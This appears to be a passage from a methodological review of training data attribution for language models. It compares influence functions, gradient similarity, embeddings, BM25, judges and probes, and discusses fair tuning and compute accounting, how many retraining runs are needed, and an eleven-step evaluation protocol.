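Even a benchmark that includes many methods can omit a useful comparison. In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues run EK-FAC on the fact-tracing and unsafe-example tests but not on data selection, so their selection results cannot show whether approximating the Hessian would have helped. They leave BM25 out of the unsafe-example test, so it is unclear how well a keyword search would have done there.

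### Equal averages, different rankings

Even if a baseline matches an influence function's average score with less compute, it may not be a safe replacement, because the two methods may succeed on different queries. Suppose that method A finds all the right documents for one query and none for another, and that method B does the reverse. Both have an average recall of 50%, but a user who has only the first query needs method A.

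Two methods can also disagree with each other even when both correlate with the true effects. If each method's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, the correlation between the two sets of scores can be anything from −0.5 to 1. It is certain to be positive only if the squares of the two methods' correlations with the true effects add up to more than 1. If the methods are equally accurate, each needs a correlation above about 0.71, which few attribution methods reach on neural networks.

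Schoenegger and Roth compared the rankings of 12 methods directly. The methods came from four families:

- gradients, in raw, normalised, optimiser-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted form
- the model's internal states, including its attention patterns
- two outside embedding models
- word overlap, including BM25.

They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for every combination. The scores from gradient and embedding methods had a negligible rank correlation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found only a modest correlation between gradient and similarity rankings in BERT, although the two kinds of method did about equally well in several of their removal tests.

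Schoenegger and Roth also tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where chance accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap paired with outside embeddings. They therefore recommend that anyone pre-filtering documents with a low-compute method choose one from the same family as the more compute-intensive method that follows.

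That advice needs some caution. Gradient similarity predicted the Hessian-based rankings well, even though the average rank correlation between them was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. The result could also come from the way they tested prediction. For each query, they fitted a classifier with one weight and one input, the difference between the two documents' scores. Such a classifier can do little more than copy the order given by gradient similarity or, if the weight is negative, reverse it. If two methods agreed on 80% of pairs for half the queries and on 20% for the other half, the classifier would be about 80% accurate throughout, but the average rank correlation would be zero. A pre-filter that ranked documents backwards for half the queries would discard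 the examples it should keep for those queries.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the top-ranked documents for 60 pairs of rankings. Repeated instructions and other prompt templates often determined BM25's choices. Gradients, internal states and one of the embedding models sometimes grouped examples by the type of response instead, for instance putting refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date. These differences help explain why the families disagree, but they did no retraining, so they cannot say which family better predicts the effect of removing data.

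### Making the comparison fair

A strong set of baselines is still misleading if one method gets better conditions than the others.

A fair comparison puts the same effort into tuning every method, including the baselines. Wang and colleagues note that benchmarks largely reuse the settings from the papers that proposed each method, although changing the damping alone can triple an influence function's score. Among baselines, BM25 normally ignores very common words such as "not". Sindlinger and colleagues kept these words in because some of their correct and incorrect sentences differ only in such words, and BM25 could not otherwise have distinguished them.

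Methods should also get equal compute, or the compute each one uses should at least be reported. If one method averages over ten trained models, the others should get ten models as well. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows the trade-off by plotting accuracy against compute per query. However, the plot leaves out the preparation that each method does once for the training data, which can determine which method uses less compute overall. Suppose that one method needs 100 GPU-hours of preparation and 0.01 GPU-hours per query, while another needs no preparation and 1 GPU-hour per query. The second uses less compute in total for up to 101 queries, and the first uses less for any larger number.

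Every method should select examples in the same way. If one method uses a step that makes its top examples more varied, the other methods need that step too, with its settings tuned for each method.

### When a judge must know the behaviour in advance

The methods should also have the same information. Judges and probes may have an unfair advantage here, because they usually need someone to say what to look for, while an influence function needs only a model output. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, gave their judge a name, a description and a scoring guide for each behaviour. They trained each probe on responses that another language model had written to score very high or very low on the same guide. They also refined the judge's prompt on 100 documents, using a stronger model's ratings as the correct answers.

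This advantage does not matter much if the developer has already identified the behaviour. Anyone who can collect 100 responses that show excessive flattery can also write a description of flattery, and choosing those responses already specifies the behaviour to look for. The judge is then a fair baseline, and its success in Rosser and Lee's positive control is a good reason to try it first. Compute was not a reason to prefer EK-FAC in that study, since it used more GPU-hours than any other method, taking about two hours on eight H200 GPUs for 25,000 documents.

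When a model gives one strange answer and nobody knows which feature of it is important, a description written too early could lead the judge to look for the wrong feature. A judge may also miss documents that cause a behaviour without resembling it, which an influence function could in principle find. To test whether influence functions do find them, researchers could plant a behaviour in a model and give every method the same outputs with no description. The judge would have to decide from the outputs alone which training examples might have led to them.

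Activation methods can also help to discover a behaviour, so the distinction is not absolute. Goodfire reports that its probe-based method can find both concerning behaviours that emerge during training and the data behind them.

### How many times to retrain

In DATE-LM's fine-tuning test, three random selections had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points on MMLU. Suppose that researchers want to detect a one-point difference between an influence function and random selection. They want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If both methods are equally noisy, the number of runs for each is

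$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 0.75^2}{1^2}\approx 8.8,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% two-sided test and the 80% power. Each method therefore needs about nine retraining runs. With one run each, the chance of detecting the difference would be only 16%, and with three runs it would be 37%.

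Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, so detecting a half-point difference takes 36. Comparing five methods with random selection gives five chances of a false positive, and dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the number of runs needed to detect a one-point difference from nine to 14.

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test, which estimates it from the same runs, needs about ten runs per method. The larger problem is that three runs give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.39 to 4.7 points. With ten runs and the same measured value, it would be 0.52 to 1.37 points.

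Using the same seeds and data order for every method can reduce the number of runs needed. If the methods' results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, about half as many runs are enough. But extra runs do not make up for a small test set.

### A protocol

In the list below, each step that names a study follows that study's practice or advice. Steps marked "synthesis" combine evidence from several tests.

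1. Write down the claim, the query and the decision that the scores should inform. Choose the test to match the claim. (Synthesis)
2. Start with a positive control in which the cause is known, as Rosser and Lee did. If the oracle does not beat random removal, change the test before comparing methods.
3. Include simple methods that do no attribution, as Jiao and colleagues recommend.
4. Add gradient similarity with the same normalisation, layers and number of models as the influence function, so that only the Hessian differs. (Synthesis)
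5. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, on queries that do not appear in the final test. (Synthesis)
6. Use the same selection procedure for every method, as Jiao and colleagues did in their pretraining test.
7. Estimate the noise from about ten pilot runs and calculate how many runs the smallest useful difference requires. (Synthesis)
8. Repeat the random control with different examples as well as different seeds. Pezeshkpour and colleagues repeated theirs 50 times.
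9. After retraining, also measure behaviours that were not the target, as Rosser and Lee did.
10. Compare the methods' rankings directly as well as their average scores, as Schoenegger and Roth advise.
11. Publish the result for each query, and list the compute for preparation separately from the compute per query. (Synthesis)
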